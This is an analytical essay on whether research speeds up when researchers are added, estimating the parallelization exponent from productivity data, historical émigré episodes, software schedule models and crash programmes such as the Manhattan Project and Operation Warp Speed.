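Measured research productivity in chips would have fallen by a factor of 18 even if the extra researchers had contributed nothing. If the number of transistors on a chip would have doubled every two years without them, research effort would still have risen 18-fold with no change in the pace of progress. So we can't tell from the fall alone whether problems got harder or the added researchers were useless.

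Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1, which rules out the second explanation. When they recalculate with a λ of 0.75, research productivity in the whole economy halves every 17 years instead of every 13. They correctly add that halving the growth of research effort, equivalent to a λ of 0.5, would not change their conclusion. At a λ of zero, however, the decline for chips would vanish, and the 41-fold decline for the economy would shrink to less than twofold.

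Charles Jones's formula for steady long-run growth shows how much the data can reveal. Rearranged, it becomes

λ × (growth rate of S) = β × (growth rate of A)

For chips, dividing the growth rate of transistors by that of researchers gives a λ/β of about 5.2. Any pair of exponents with this ratio fits the history equally well, such as λ = 1 and β = 0.19, or λ = 0.4 and β = 0.08. A λ of 0.4 is realistic. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) uses it in its growth model because it is consistent with the paper's survey of earlier estimates.

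Now suppose that the number of chip researchers suddenly rises a hundredfold and stays there.

| | λ = 1, β = 0.19 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time from 1971 to 2014 | 2 years | 2 years |
| Doubling time just after the jump | 7 days | 4 months |
| Time until chips hold 1,000 times as many transistors | 5 months | a little over 4 years |

At the historical pace, a thousandfold increase takes 20 years. Both pairs predict a large speedup, but one predicted speedup is ten times as large as the other. If both series had grown perfectly steadily, we could not determine which pair to believe from any amount of data from 1971 to 2014.

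The ratio is enough to forecast long-run growth, or the outcome of a loop in which software produces more AI researchers, but the immediate effect of a surge in researchers depends only on λ.

### Estimates of the two exponents

Real data never grow perfectly steadily, so in principle the fluctuations could separate λ from β. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) tests how well this works. In Bloom and colleagues' data for the American economy, the correlation between researcher numbers and productivity is 0.974. A useful rule for judging how well data can tell two such variables apart is to multiply the number of observations by one minus the square of the correlation. By this rule, the 67 years of data are worth only about three years of uncorrelated data. If the correlation were 0.5, they would be worth about 50.

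Erdil and colleagues then fitted a version of the idea production function that allows for random shocks. The best fit for the American economy has a λ of 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, so they can't reject a λ of zero at the usual level of significance. They conclude that the data alone give only weak evidence that the number of researchers affects productivity at all. But the data are also compatible with a λ of 1, or even 2, and anyone who already believes that λ is well above zero can estimate the ratio from them with some confidence.

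| Field | λ | 90 percent range | λ/β | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | 1.33 | 0 to 2.7 | 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.34 |
| Stockfish chess program | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Computer vision | 1.41 | 0.29 to 6.0 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.48 | 0.27 to 6.7 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.7 |
| Logic (SAT) solvers | 2.14 | 0.39 to 11.3 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.9 |
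| Linear programming | 1.26 | 0.22 to 5.8 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.1 |

The ranges in the first two rows are approximations calculated from the standard errors. Computer vision and reinforcement learning are branches of AI; in reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints.

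Stockfish is the only case with a reasonably precise λ. Developers have updated this open-source chess program hundreds of times since 2013, testing the changes on a shared platform. Erdil and colleagues could therefore compare the number of tests per day with how much less computing each version needed to play equally well. The two series moved together much less closely than in the American data. Fitted to the first 80 percent of the record, the model predicted the rest somewhat better than one in which testing made no difference. At a λ of 0.39, a hundredfold increase in tests would make progress about six times as fast. But this record counts tests rather than researchers, and developers may have run more tests because progress looked promising.

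For Stockfish, dividing the two growth rates gives a λ/β of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. Forecasters often use this shortcut for fields with little data, but it can give very inaccurate estimates when growth isn't steady.

The other four rows are much weaker evidence than they look. For each field, Erdil and colleagues combined a single observation, the average pace of improvement over the whole period, with a deliberately vague prior assumption about λ, centred on 1, so the results for λ depend heavily on that assumption. The two AI figures are close to the average λ of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues report for AI research. Across the range for computer vision, a hundredfold increase in researchers would make progress anywhere from 4 times to a trillion times as fast, so the central figure is of little use for forecasting.

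The underlying measurements are also flawed, and better statistics would not fix them. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by counting authors of papers in each field, which misses the computing power for experiments that also helped improve AI software. They inferred the pace of progress in SAT solvers from a paper's remark that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. Even national statistics can differ widely. For example, one estimate puts China's productivity growth at 3.6 percent a year from 1978 to 2004, while another puts it near zero. Bloom and colleagues left out the falling price of light because they couldn't add up all the research behind generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

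### Percentages and absolute gains

Bloom and colleagues compare percentage growth with the absolute number of researchers, but Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions that benchmark. One percent of a rich economy is far more than 1 percent of a poor one, so a researcher who adds a smaller percentage may still add more goods. For example, each chip researcher in 2014 added vastly more transistors per year than a researcher in 1971.

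Across the whole economy, the gain per researcher has declined even when measured in absolute rather than percentage terms. From 1948 to 2014, productivity rose about 2.5-fold and research effort about 30-fold, so the absolute gain per researcher fell to roughly a twelfth. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They use percentages to test growth models like Romer's. The choice affects β but not λ.

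### New products

Economists such as Young attribute the lack of acceleration to a growing number of products, each with about as many researchers as before. Bloom and colleagues studied single products, such as corn and computer chips, partly to respond to this argument. If research effort on corn rises 23-fold and yields grow no faster, the spread of researchers over more products can't be the reason.

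Philippe Aghion and co-authors replied in 2025 that this doesn't settle the matter. Each product may get harder to improve as it matures, while entrepreneurs keep replacing old products with new ones that are still easy to improve. A study of corn, one of the oldest products, would then find a steep decline even if the economy as a whole still had plenty of easy improvements. Trammell finds the reply sound but still guesses that ideas getting harder to find explains most of the long decline in progress per researcher.

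Trammell noticed that most models of this kind imply that people would gain enormously from having fewer products. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) calculates that, under standard assumptions, permanently returning to the variety of goods available in early modern times would be worth as much as a hundredfold rise in the level of output. Young's assumption of steeply diminishing returns on each product avoids this conclusion, but the paper describes that assumption as empirically questionable.

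Both kinds of model predict steady growth as long as the number of products rises along with the number of researchers. They differ on what happens in a surge when the number of products stays small. A hundred times as many researchers, all working on a few products, could make very large gains in the other models but very little progress in Young's.

### Ideas or growth

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, question Bloom and colleagues' assumption that slow economic growth is a sign of few ideas. Regulation, market structure or other changes could also slow growth by stopping good ideas from raising output. Fort and colleagues therefore use patents to measure ideas separately from growth, in a dataset that covers all American companies with employees from 1977 to 2021.

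One study finds the familiar pattern, in which research spending rose threefold while growth stayed flat. Yet patents per research dollar rose. When a company increased its research spending by 1 percent, its patents rose by 0.26 percent at the start of the period and by 0.48 percent at the end. Companies whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. The part of growth that patents don't explain declined.

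Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because companies may patent more when the law changes or when software becomes easier to patent. Fort and colleagues answer that an increase in worthless patents should have weakened the link between patents and growth. They accept that the most important ideas may go unpatented and may have become harder to find. They also suggest that companies may now benefit less from one another's ideas, which would be a problem with research after all.

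The figures of 0.26 and 0.48 resemble estimates of λ. If they are read that way, a hundredfold increase in spending would bring between 3 and 9 times as many patents. But they describe one company changing its spending while others keep theirs the same. When all companies expand together, they may duplicate one another's work or learn more from one another. Fort and colleagues also warn that the estimates are not causal, since a company may spend more because it already has a promising idea.

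If Fort and colleagues are right, faster research might not bring much faster economic growth. EIG, the think tank where Goldschlag works, applies this to AI in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. A growing supply of AI geniuses is what an economy short of ideas needs, but it would help less if something else is holding growth back. Fort and colleagues' results are mildly encouraging about the speed of research itself, because they give no sign that extra research spending has become less effective.

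### From a slow rise to a sudden surge

At the American rate of about 5 percent a year, research effort takes roughly 90 years to grow a hundredfold. In that time universities train new specialists, companies build laboratories, fields divide into smaller ones, and instruments and computers improve. The historical record includes the benefits of these adjustments, but a one-year surge would allow few of them. Even a precise estimate of λ from the past century might be too high for the first years of a surge. AI researchers, who need no training, could adjust faster than people, but we can't estimate how much faster from the historical record.

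To separate λ from β, economists need cases in which the number of researchers changes quickly while the state of technology hardly changes. The difficulty of the problems is then nearly the same before and after, so

λ = log(new speed / old speed) / log(new number / old number)

If a field triples its researchers and its progress doubles in speed, λ is 0.63. Economists could estimate β from a field with constant staff. If its technology doubles and its growth rate falls by a quarter, β is about 0.4. In both cases, economists would also have to record equipment and computing power, or they could mistake a shortage of either for crowding.

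The reason researcher numbers changed also matters, because funders tend to put money into fields that are about to advance, which makes extra researchers look more productive than they are. Erdil and colleagues looked for an outside event that affected Stockfish's progress only by changing the number of tests, and did not find a good one. The most useful cases would be those where researchers arrived or left for reasons unrelated to their field's prospects, as has happened in wars and political expulsions. A few such cases with increases of different sizes would be better still, since only a large increase could reveal a ceiling like Trammell's.

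## What happened when researchers were suddenly added or removed

Political upheavals suddenly brought German Jewish chemists to the United States after 1933 and Soviet mathematicians after 1991. Studies of these two arrivals had nearly opposite results.

### Soviet mathematicians in America

For decades, Soviet censors opened mathematicians' letters, and nobody could publish abroad without permission. Soviet and American mathematicians therefore came to concentrate on different fields. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and 336 settled in the United States. They added only about 1.5 percent to the number of active mathematicians there, but they were unusually productive, and their share of papers in the fields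 Soviet mathematicians had most emphasized relative to Americans rose to about 12 percent.

Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), compared Americans whose earlier work overlapped with Soviet research to Americans whose work did not. Complete overlap reduced an American's output by about 0.13 papers a year, or 2.2 papers between 1992 and 2008, a third of the average. Few Americans' work overlapped that much, but the quarter with the most overlap also wrote roughly 12 to 20 percent fewer highly cited papers, and young mathematicians among them became much more likely to stop publishing.

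The Americans did learn from the newcomers. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years until a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, suggested a way to approach it. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled.

To estimate the effect on total output, Borjas and Doran predicted how many papers the Americans would have written if nobody had come. They used one method for the first eight years and another for the whole period.

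| Papers per year | 1992 to 1999 | 1992 to 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted without the émigrés | 9,482 | 7,548 |
| Written by Americans already active before 1990 | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Written by émigrés | 371 | 432 |
| Actual total | 9,246 | 7,831 |

In the first eight years, the Americans lost more papers than the émigrés added. Over the longer period, they lost only about a third as many as the émigrés added, a loss too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence for displacement is strong for the Americans who competed directly with the émigrés, but much weaker for American mathematics as a whole. The predictions are also rough, since Americans with the least overlap published 39 percent more than predicted in the first eight years, perhaps because some of their colleagues moved into their fields.

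The study's main weakness is that it measures progress by counting papers. If journals print a fixed number of pages, a better theorem can replace a worse one without changing the total. Borjas and Doran also checked citations and found a small increase that could be due to chance.

### German Jewish chemists in America

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. By 1941, German and Austrian universities had dismissed 93 of their 535 chemists, 26 of whom found work in the United States. *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) examines whether Americans then invented more in the émigrés' fields.

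Moser and colleagues compared 60 classes of American patents in which émigré German chemists had at least one patent with 106 classes in which only other German chemists did. The comparison left out the émigrés' own patents. In the émigrés' classes, patents by American inventors rose from 149 per class a year before 1933 to 287 afterwards, while in the other classes they rose only from 218 to 249. After adjusting for other differences, Moser and colleagues estimated the gain at 75 patents per class a year, or 31 percent.

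The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore also estimated the gain from the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when nobody was choosing a field with emigration in mind. This raised the estimate to 71 percent, possibly because antisemitism at many American universities and companies had kept the émigrés out of the most promising fields.

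The 26 professors alone are unlikely to have caused effects this large. A gain of 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes comes to about 4,500 a year, or more than 170 per professor, although some patents count in several classes. The professors were part of a larger emigration that included at least 34 younger chemists, who worked mostly in the same fields. Other causes may also have contributed, since the gain was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s. When Moser and colleagues account for each class's earlier trend, the estimates become less precise, and many of the yearly ones are no longer statistically significant.

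### Why the results differ

Established researchers did not become more productive in either case. American chemists in the émigrés' fields who had patented before 1933 became, if anything, slightly less likely to patent again. The gain came from people new to those fields. About 35 percent more inventors entered them than the comparison suggests would have otherwise, and three-quarters of the extra entrants had no earlier patent in any of the 166 classes. Some worked directly with the émigrés, whose 47 co-inventors had 8 patents before 1933 and 568 afterwards, mostly in the émigrés' fields.

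American mathematics had little room for such newcomers. Between 1990 and 1994, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in departments that trained PhDs rose only from 6,008 to 6,147, and at the leading departments it fell. Unemployment among new American PhDs had reached 12 percent in 1991. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help the Soviet mathematicians settle into American universities, and all refused. Inventors, by contrast, can work for companies, and the patent office doesn't limit how many patents it grants.

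Comparisons between countries also support this explanation. In the ten countries with the most mathematicians, those mathematicians whose work overlapped with Soviet research lost more where more émigrés arrived and where they competed with foreigners for space in the same journals. The sample is small, but competition for jobs and journal space accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in losses between these countries.

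Part of the difference may come from who was counted. Borjas and Doran's totals leave out Americans who began publishing after 1989, but newcomers produced the gain in chemistry. They looked separately at doctoral students and found that those with a Soviet adviser published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than others, while students whose American advisers did Soviet-style research published fewer. Since far more students had American advisers, the net effect was probably slightly negative.

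### Losing scientists and losing buildings

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) compared German and Austrian science departments that lost many scientists to the Nazi dismissals with departments that lost few. It also compared departments damaged by Allied bombing with those that were not. Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output stayed lower for decades. The same percentage loss of buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered.

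This is some of the most direct evidence that researchers are scarcer than the things they work with. However, a bombed department could rebuild or borrow a laboratory, and research in the 1940s needed cheaper equipment than much of physics does now. The dismissed scientists were better than average, and many continued their work abroad, so the loss to science as a whole was smaller than the loss to their departments.

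Waldinger's related work found that colleagues who stayed did not become less productive, although doctoral students who had lost eminent supervisors did worse. The lasting decline came from weaker hiring. The remaining scientists also did not publish more once their competitors had gone, as they should have if crowding had been holding them back. However, political upheaval in German universities could have hidden such a gain.

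*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) did find that other researchers filled the gap. It compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely with similar fields whose eminent scientists lived on. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the field. The number of articles by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by 8.6 percent on average, according to the working-paper version. These articles were more likely than usual to become highly cited, and many of their authors were new to the field.

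When a star scientist dies, a field loses a researcher but also someone who influenced what it accepts and funds, so the result is better evidence about limited attention than about the number of researchers. Outsiders entered only where the remaining scientists were fairly open to new ideas. They may also have left other fields to do so, in which case part of the 8.6 percent increase is work that moved between fields, not a gain for science as a whole.

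### What more money buys

Funders usually add researchers by adding money. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, ranks grant applications by their reviewers' scores and funds them in order until the budget runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are almost equally good, so luck partly determines which research areas get slightly more money. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) uses this luck to compare areas that received more money than expected with areas that received less.

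An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies, or about one for every two to three grants. Half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted, so studies that look at a single disease miss much of the benefit. Azoulay and colleagues also counted related patents that did not cite the funded research, to check whether public money was merely replacing companies' own work. But patents vary greatly in value, and an area that receives a windfall can hire people away from areas that do not.

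When every research area gets more money at once, there may be no extra scientists to hire. The economist Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that much of the extra federal research money in the United States goes into higher salaries, because training scientists takes years. He estimated that studies that ignore this overstate the effect of research spending by 30 to 50 percent.

This also matters for estimates of λ, the parallelization exponent. Suppose a government doubles research spending and wages rise by 30 percent, so the number of researchers rises by 54 percent. If research then goes 54 percent faster, λ is 1. Someone who compared speed with spending alone would estimate λ at 0.62 and mistake a shortage of researchers for crowding. Bloom and colleagues avoid this mistake by adjusting for wages.

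### Discoveries made more than once

If several teams are close to the same result, losing one of them should delay it only briefly. The sociologist Robert Merton believed that most discoveries had several teams close to making them. In 1961, he reported on 264 discoveries that more than one person had made independently. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and the rest had between four and nine. Merton thought many more went unrecorded, because researchers often drop a project when someone else publishes first. In a survey of about 1,700 scientists that Warren Hagstrom published in 1974, nearly two-thirds said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once.

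But extra researchers can add a lot even when duplication is frequent. Suppose ten teams are looking for the same result, and each would need ten years on average but could succeed at any time. On average, the first success would come after one year. Removing one team would delay it by only about six weeks, but a hundred teams would find the result in about five weeks. Ten times as many teams would be ten times as fast, so λ is 1.

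Now suppose the result depends on a new instrument, and every team needs exactly a year after it arrives to get the result. All ten teams finish together, and removing nine of them or adding ninety more wouldn't change the date. Both cases produce many simultaneous discoveries, but extra teams make the discovery come sooner only in the first.

The time between the first and second discovery is more informative, because it is roughly how much longer the world would have waited without the first discoverer. In the first case it averages just over a year, and in the second it is zero. Many famous "simultaneous" discoveries were years apart. Charles Darwin, for example, worked out natural selection about twenty years before Alfred Russel Wallace did.

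Duplication can also be common while many possible discoveries go unmade. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton showed in the 1970s that chance could explain much of the pattern in lists like Merton's. If people come upon discoveries at random, the ratio of triple to double discoveries in Merton's list implies an average of about 0.85 discoverers for each possible discovery. 43 percent of possible discoveries would then have gone unmade during the period, leaving plenty for additional researchers to find. But chance alone doesn't explain the largest cases. It would produce fewer than one discovery made by six people, while Merton's list has eight, presumably because researchers crowd around famous problems.

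### From a few percent to a hundredfold

Small changes in the number of researchers give very imprecise estimates of λ. If we measure the Soviet mathematicians' contribution to research effort by the papers they wrote, Borjas and Doran's figures for 1992 to 2008 imply a λ of about 0.7, with a 95 percent range from slightly below 0 to 1.4. For 1992 to 1999, the best estimate is negative and the top of the range is only 0.4. At a λ of 0.4, a hundredfold increase in researchers would speed up research about sixfold, and at 1.4 it would speed it up about 630-fold.

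A precise estimate would not settle the question either, because crowding can lower λ as the number of researchers grows. None of these studies involves an increase close to a hundredfold, so wartime projects are worth examining even though they have no comparison groups.

The studies help show what has to grow along with the number of researchers. In chemistry, new inventors could find employers and patent their work, but mathematicians competed for a nearly fixed number of posts. A company that runs more copies of an AI researcher would not need university posts for them, but it would still need computing power for their experiments and a way to decide which results to pursue.

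## Engineering schedules and crash programmes

Software is a useful place to start because managers have recorded the effort, staff and duration of hundreds of projects, whereas wartime projects have no comparison groups.

### What it costs to finish software early

The best-known records are those behind COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981 using data on 63 projects. USC Center for Software Engineering (2000) describes its successor, COCOMO II, which Boehm's group fitted to 161 projects. For a typical project, its schedule formula is roughly

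duration in months = 3.67 × (person-months of work)^0.32

A project that requires 1,000 person-months of work normally takes about 33 months, with an average staff of 30. A project with eight times as much work takes only about twice as long, with four times as many people, because a larger product has more parts that people can build separately.

Managers who want the 33-month project sooner can plan for a larger team from the start, which avoids having to train newcomers halfway through. In COCOMO II, finishing in three-quarters of the normal time adds 43 percent to the total work, partly because the team has to settle more of the design early and do more of the testing in parallel. The project then takes 25 months and needs about 57 people, nearly twice as many as on the normal schedule, which corresponds to a λ of 0.45. Three-quarters of the normal time is also the shortest schedule the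 model allows, so in the model hiring can't make a project more than a third faster.

Other estimates of the extra work differ widely. *Effect of Schedule Compression on Project Effort*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, compared the work that rushed projects took with what COCOMO II would have predicted at a normal pace. It used the original 161 projects and a later, partly overlapping set of 192. SLIM, a rival model by Lawrence Putnam, assumes that work rises with the fourth power of speed. Other estimators disputed that assumption from the start.

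| Estimate | Extra work to finish in 75 percent of the normal time | Average staff needed | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCOMO, 1981 | 23 percent | 1.6 times | 0.58 |
| COCOMO II, 2000 | 43 percent | 1.9 times | 0.45 |
| Yang and colleagues, later projects | 62 percent | 2.2 times | 0.37 |
| Yang and colleagues, original projects | 94 percent | 2.6 times | 0.30 |
| SLIM | 216 percent | 4.2 times | 0.20 |

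The measured figures rest on only about a dozen severely rushed projects in each set, and some of those may have needed extra work for other reasons. The schedule formula is not very accurate either. *Achievements and Challenges in Cocomo-Based Software Resource Estimation* (Boehm and Valerdi, 2008) reports that it came within 30 percent of the true duration for 64 percent of the projects it was fitted to. Yang and colleagues found that 19 of the 99 projects whose managers reported a normal schedule had finished in less than 77 percent of the predicted time. Either those managers didn't realise how hard they were pushing, or the formula overestimated how long their projects would take.

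Better organisation can reduce the losses. In an example from the USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual*, a 100,000-line program takes about three times as much work under the worst conditions as under the best. The conditions include how well the team works together and how early it settles the overall design. In Trammell's terms, these are part of a project's parallelization technology.

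All of these projects predate AI coding tools. The research centre that maintains the model still listed its next version, COCOMO III, as a research project in February 2024 (Boehm CSSE, 2024). Most experiments with AI coding tools have timed individual programmers on individual tasks, so they don't show how long a whole project would take.

The older figures give a rough limit for tools that only write code. In COCOMO II, programming (detailed design, coding and unit testing) takes up 56 percent of the schedule in the smallest projects and 40 percent in the largest. The rest is overall design, integration and final testing. If AI did the programming instantly and changed nothing else, the smallest projects would be 2.3 times as fast and the largest 1.7 times. AI systems that also do overall design and final testing could exceed these limits.

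### Paying for several approaches at once

COCOMO assumes that the team knows what it is building. In research, people often don't know which approach will work, and trying several at once can save time even if nobody works any faster.

Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, studied this problem for the US Air Force. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) concluded that parallel projects make most sense when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes through the example Nelson published in 1961.

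The Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and has a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, while a poor one needs $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force develops a good design if it finds one and a poor one otherwise.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
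| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months |
| Five at once | $104 million | 42 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 66 months |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one, because the second often saves the Air Force from developing a poor design. Scherer added the option of trying prototypes one after another, which Nelson did not consider. Building three at once costs about $10 million more than trying up to three in turn, but it saves 19 months. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three at once is the best choice in the table.

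The fighter takes at least 40 months no matter how many prototypes the Air Force builds, because the Air Force has to test prototypes before it can develop a good design. Building unlimited prototypes in parallel therefore makes the project at most 1.45 times as fast as building only one.

The last gains in speed are also the most expensive. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, considers 60 possible approaches to a problem, each with a 5 percent chance of success, a cost of $1,000 and a duration of one period. The chance that at least one works is 95 percent. Scherer's formulas give these averages if the researchers stop after the first round that succeeds:

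| Approaches tried at once | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $19,000 | 19 periods |
| 10 | $24,000 | 2.4 periods |
| 30 | $36,000 | 1.2 periods |
| 60 | $60,000 | 1 period |

Trying ten approaches at a time instead of one makes the search eight times as fast and costs about a quarter more. Going from 30 approaches at a time to 60 saves a fifth of a period and costs two-thirds more. Trying approaches together is more attractive if the teams can exchange ideas as they work, and less attractive if each failure teaches researchers something about the next approach.

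These are calculations, and Scherer warned that the real trade-off is exceptionally difficult to measure because nobody can repeat a research project under controlled conditions. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971), in *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, studied 29 product innovations using managers' estimates of what faster projects would have cost, though the managers had never run those faster versions. If finishing 1 percent sooner costs 1 percent more, λ is about 0.5, and if it costs 2 percent more, λ is about 0.33.

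Some practitioners denied that there was a trade-off between speed and cost. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, told Scherer in the early 1960s that the quickest way was also the cheapest. Speeding up a slow project can save money, because the project pays for buildings and administrators over a shorter period. Scherer replied that, beyond a certain pace, going faster costs more.

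### The Manhattan Project

In May 1942, American officials were backing five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million. They took four into production. Scherer recounts that gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge had looked like the two best methods of separating uranium in December 1941. The centrifuge proved unworkable at the time, and officials cancelled its production plant in November 1942. If they had backed only one of the two favourites, they might well have chosen the centrifuge. The uranium for the Hiroshima bomb went through both gaseous diffusion and a third method, electromagnetic separation.

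The project also developed two bomb designs. One fired a piece of uranium into another, as in a gun, and the other used explosives to compress a ball of plutonium. At first, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory hoped to use the gun design for plutonium too. But in 1944, tests on the first plutonium from a reactor showed that it would start to react too early in a gun. That left compression as the only way to use plutonium, and a small group had already been working on it for a year.

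Nobody could have made this discovery much sooner, because it needed plutonium from a working reactor. The first experimental reactor ran in December 1942, a pilot reactor in November 1943 and the first full-scale one in September 1944. The engineers saved time by starting work on the full-scale plant before the pilot had run. The risk became clear when the first full-scale reactor shut down soon after starting, because a by-product was absorbing its neutrons. Adding fuel solved the problem, which was possible because the builders had left room for it.

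A less cautious design could have required months of rebuilding. Pessoa, Naess and colleagues (2025) simulated industrial research in *A Hybrid Agent-Based and System Dynamics Framework for Modelling Project Execution*. In their simulation, doing tasks in sequence instead of in parallel cut time spent on rework by 88 percent. The figure depends on the model's assumptions, but it illustrates how much rework overlapping stages can cause.

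The whole project cost about $2 billion at the time. More than four-fifths of that went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium, several of which used competing methods, and only about 4 percent went to Los Alamos. Most of the money therefore paid for factories rather than researchers.

The Manhattan Project took about three years from the Army's takeover in mid-1942 to the first test in July 1945. Britain needed almost six years, from 1947 to 1952, although its scientists knew that a bomb was possible and some of them had worked at Los Alamos. The gap suggests that the American effort saved years, but Britain was also poorer and no longer at war, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the saving came from pursuing several routes in parallel.

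### Operation Warp Speed

The American government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to speed up the development of Covid-19 vaccines. It backed six candidates, two from each of three technologies, and had spent or committed roughly $18 billion by late 2020. Companies normally wait for good trial results before they build production lines. The government instead paid for manufacturing while the trials were still running, and accepted that it might have to throw away doses of any vaccine that failed.

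Regulators authorised the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The previous record was about four years, for mumps. The programme deserves only part of the credit for the difference. Researchers had spent years studying related viruses and the technology behind the first two vaccines, and the second, from Moderna, was already in human trials when the programme began. Pfizer paid for its own development, though the government had agreed to buy 100 million doses if the vaccine worked.

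Money could shorten some steps of the final vaccine trials but not others. To compare the vaccinated group with the others, researchers had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the virus. Twice as many volunteers produce infections about twice as fast, so the companies recruited tens of thousands. But volunteers needed two doses three or four weeks apart, and regulators wanted at least half of them followed for two months after the second dose. Those steps take about three months with any number of volunteers. Pfizer's final trial took four and a half months from start to authorisation, so more volunteers could have saved six or seven weeks at most.

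Manufacturing was harder to speed up than the government had hoped. The target was 300 million doses by January 2021, but companies had released only about 60 million by the end of that month. Even so, paying for production early allowed vaccination to begin within days of authorisation.

### When a problem is ready

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) ask how to tell whether a problem is ready for a crash programme. They say a problem has a large "surface area" if many people can usefully work on it at once. Three signs of this are that researchers already know the sub-problems, have several possible ways around each obstacle, and can test ideas quickly.

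By 1942, physicists could list what a bomb required, including enriched uranium and precisely shaped explosives. Levin and Maas argue that ten years earlier, spending even 40 percent of American output would probably not have produced a bomb by 1935, because nobody would have known what to spend it on. Covid-19 vaccines also met the conditions. Earlier work had identified the part of the virus to target, there were several ways to make a vaccine, and trials were fast because so many people were catching the disease.

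Levin and Maas were mainly interested in AI that matches people at every mental task. In 2020 they thought such AI was probably not ready for a crash programme, partly because no AI laboratory had attracted even a few billion dollars a year. The leading laboratories now spend far more than that. Levin and Maas would count this spending as a sign that the laboratories have found useful ways to use the money, but they also warn that funders can be wrong.

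Famous crash programmes give a misleading impression of how often funders are right, because people mostly remember the ones that worked. Levin and Maas argue that large-scale engineering will probably work for AI at some point because it worked for the Manhattan Project, the Apollo moon landings, the Human Genome Project and two large physics experiments. They mention a failure only in a footnote, on DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative. It spent about $100 million a year between 1983 and 1993 trying to build general machine intelligence, when researchers had only a primitive idea of what that would require.

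The war on cancer is a larger example. In 1971 President Nixon called for the kind of effort that had split the atom and put people on the moon, and some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976. The National Cancer Institute's budget roughly tripled in five years. The biologist Sol Spiegelman had warned that an all-out effort would be like trying to reach the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. Researchers did not yet know which genes drive cancer, so they could not divide the search for a cure into known sub-problems. They also needed years to find out whether a treatment had cured anyone.

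The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. Smoking explains much of the rise. Doctors did learn to cure most cases of testicular cancer and childhood leukaemia. The money also paid for basic biology that later proved essential. In 1976, researchers showed that a cancer-causing gene in a virus had come from a normal gene in animal cells. Imatinib, a drug that blocks the protein made by a cancer-causing version of another normal gene, reached the market in 2001.

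## Whether better thinking can replace laboratory and clinical experiments

Cancer researchers in the 1970s had to wait years to learn whether a treatment had cured anyone, and hiring more researchers would not have shortened the wait. Better thinking might still help if it lets researchers skip some experiments or choose more informative ones. Whether it helps depends on whether the research is limited by how many experiments can run at once, how long each one takes, or how much researchers learn from each one.

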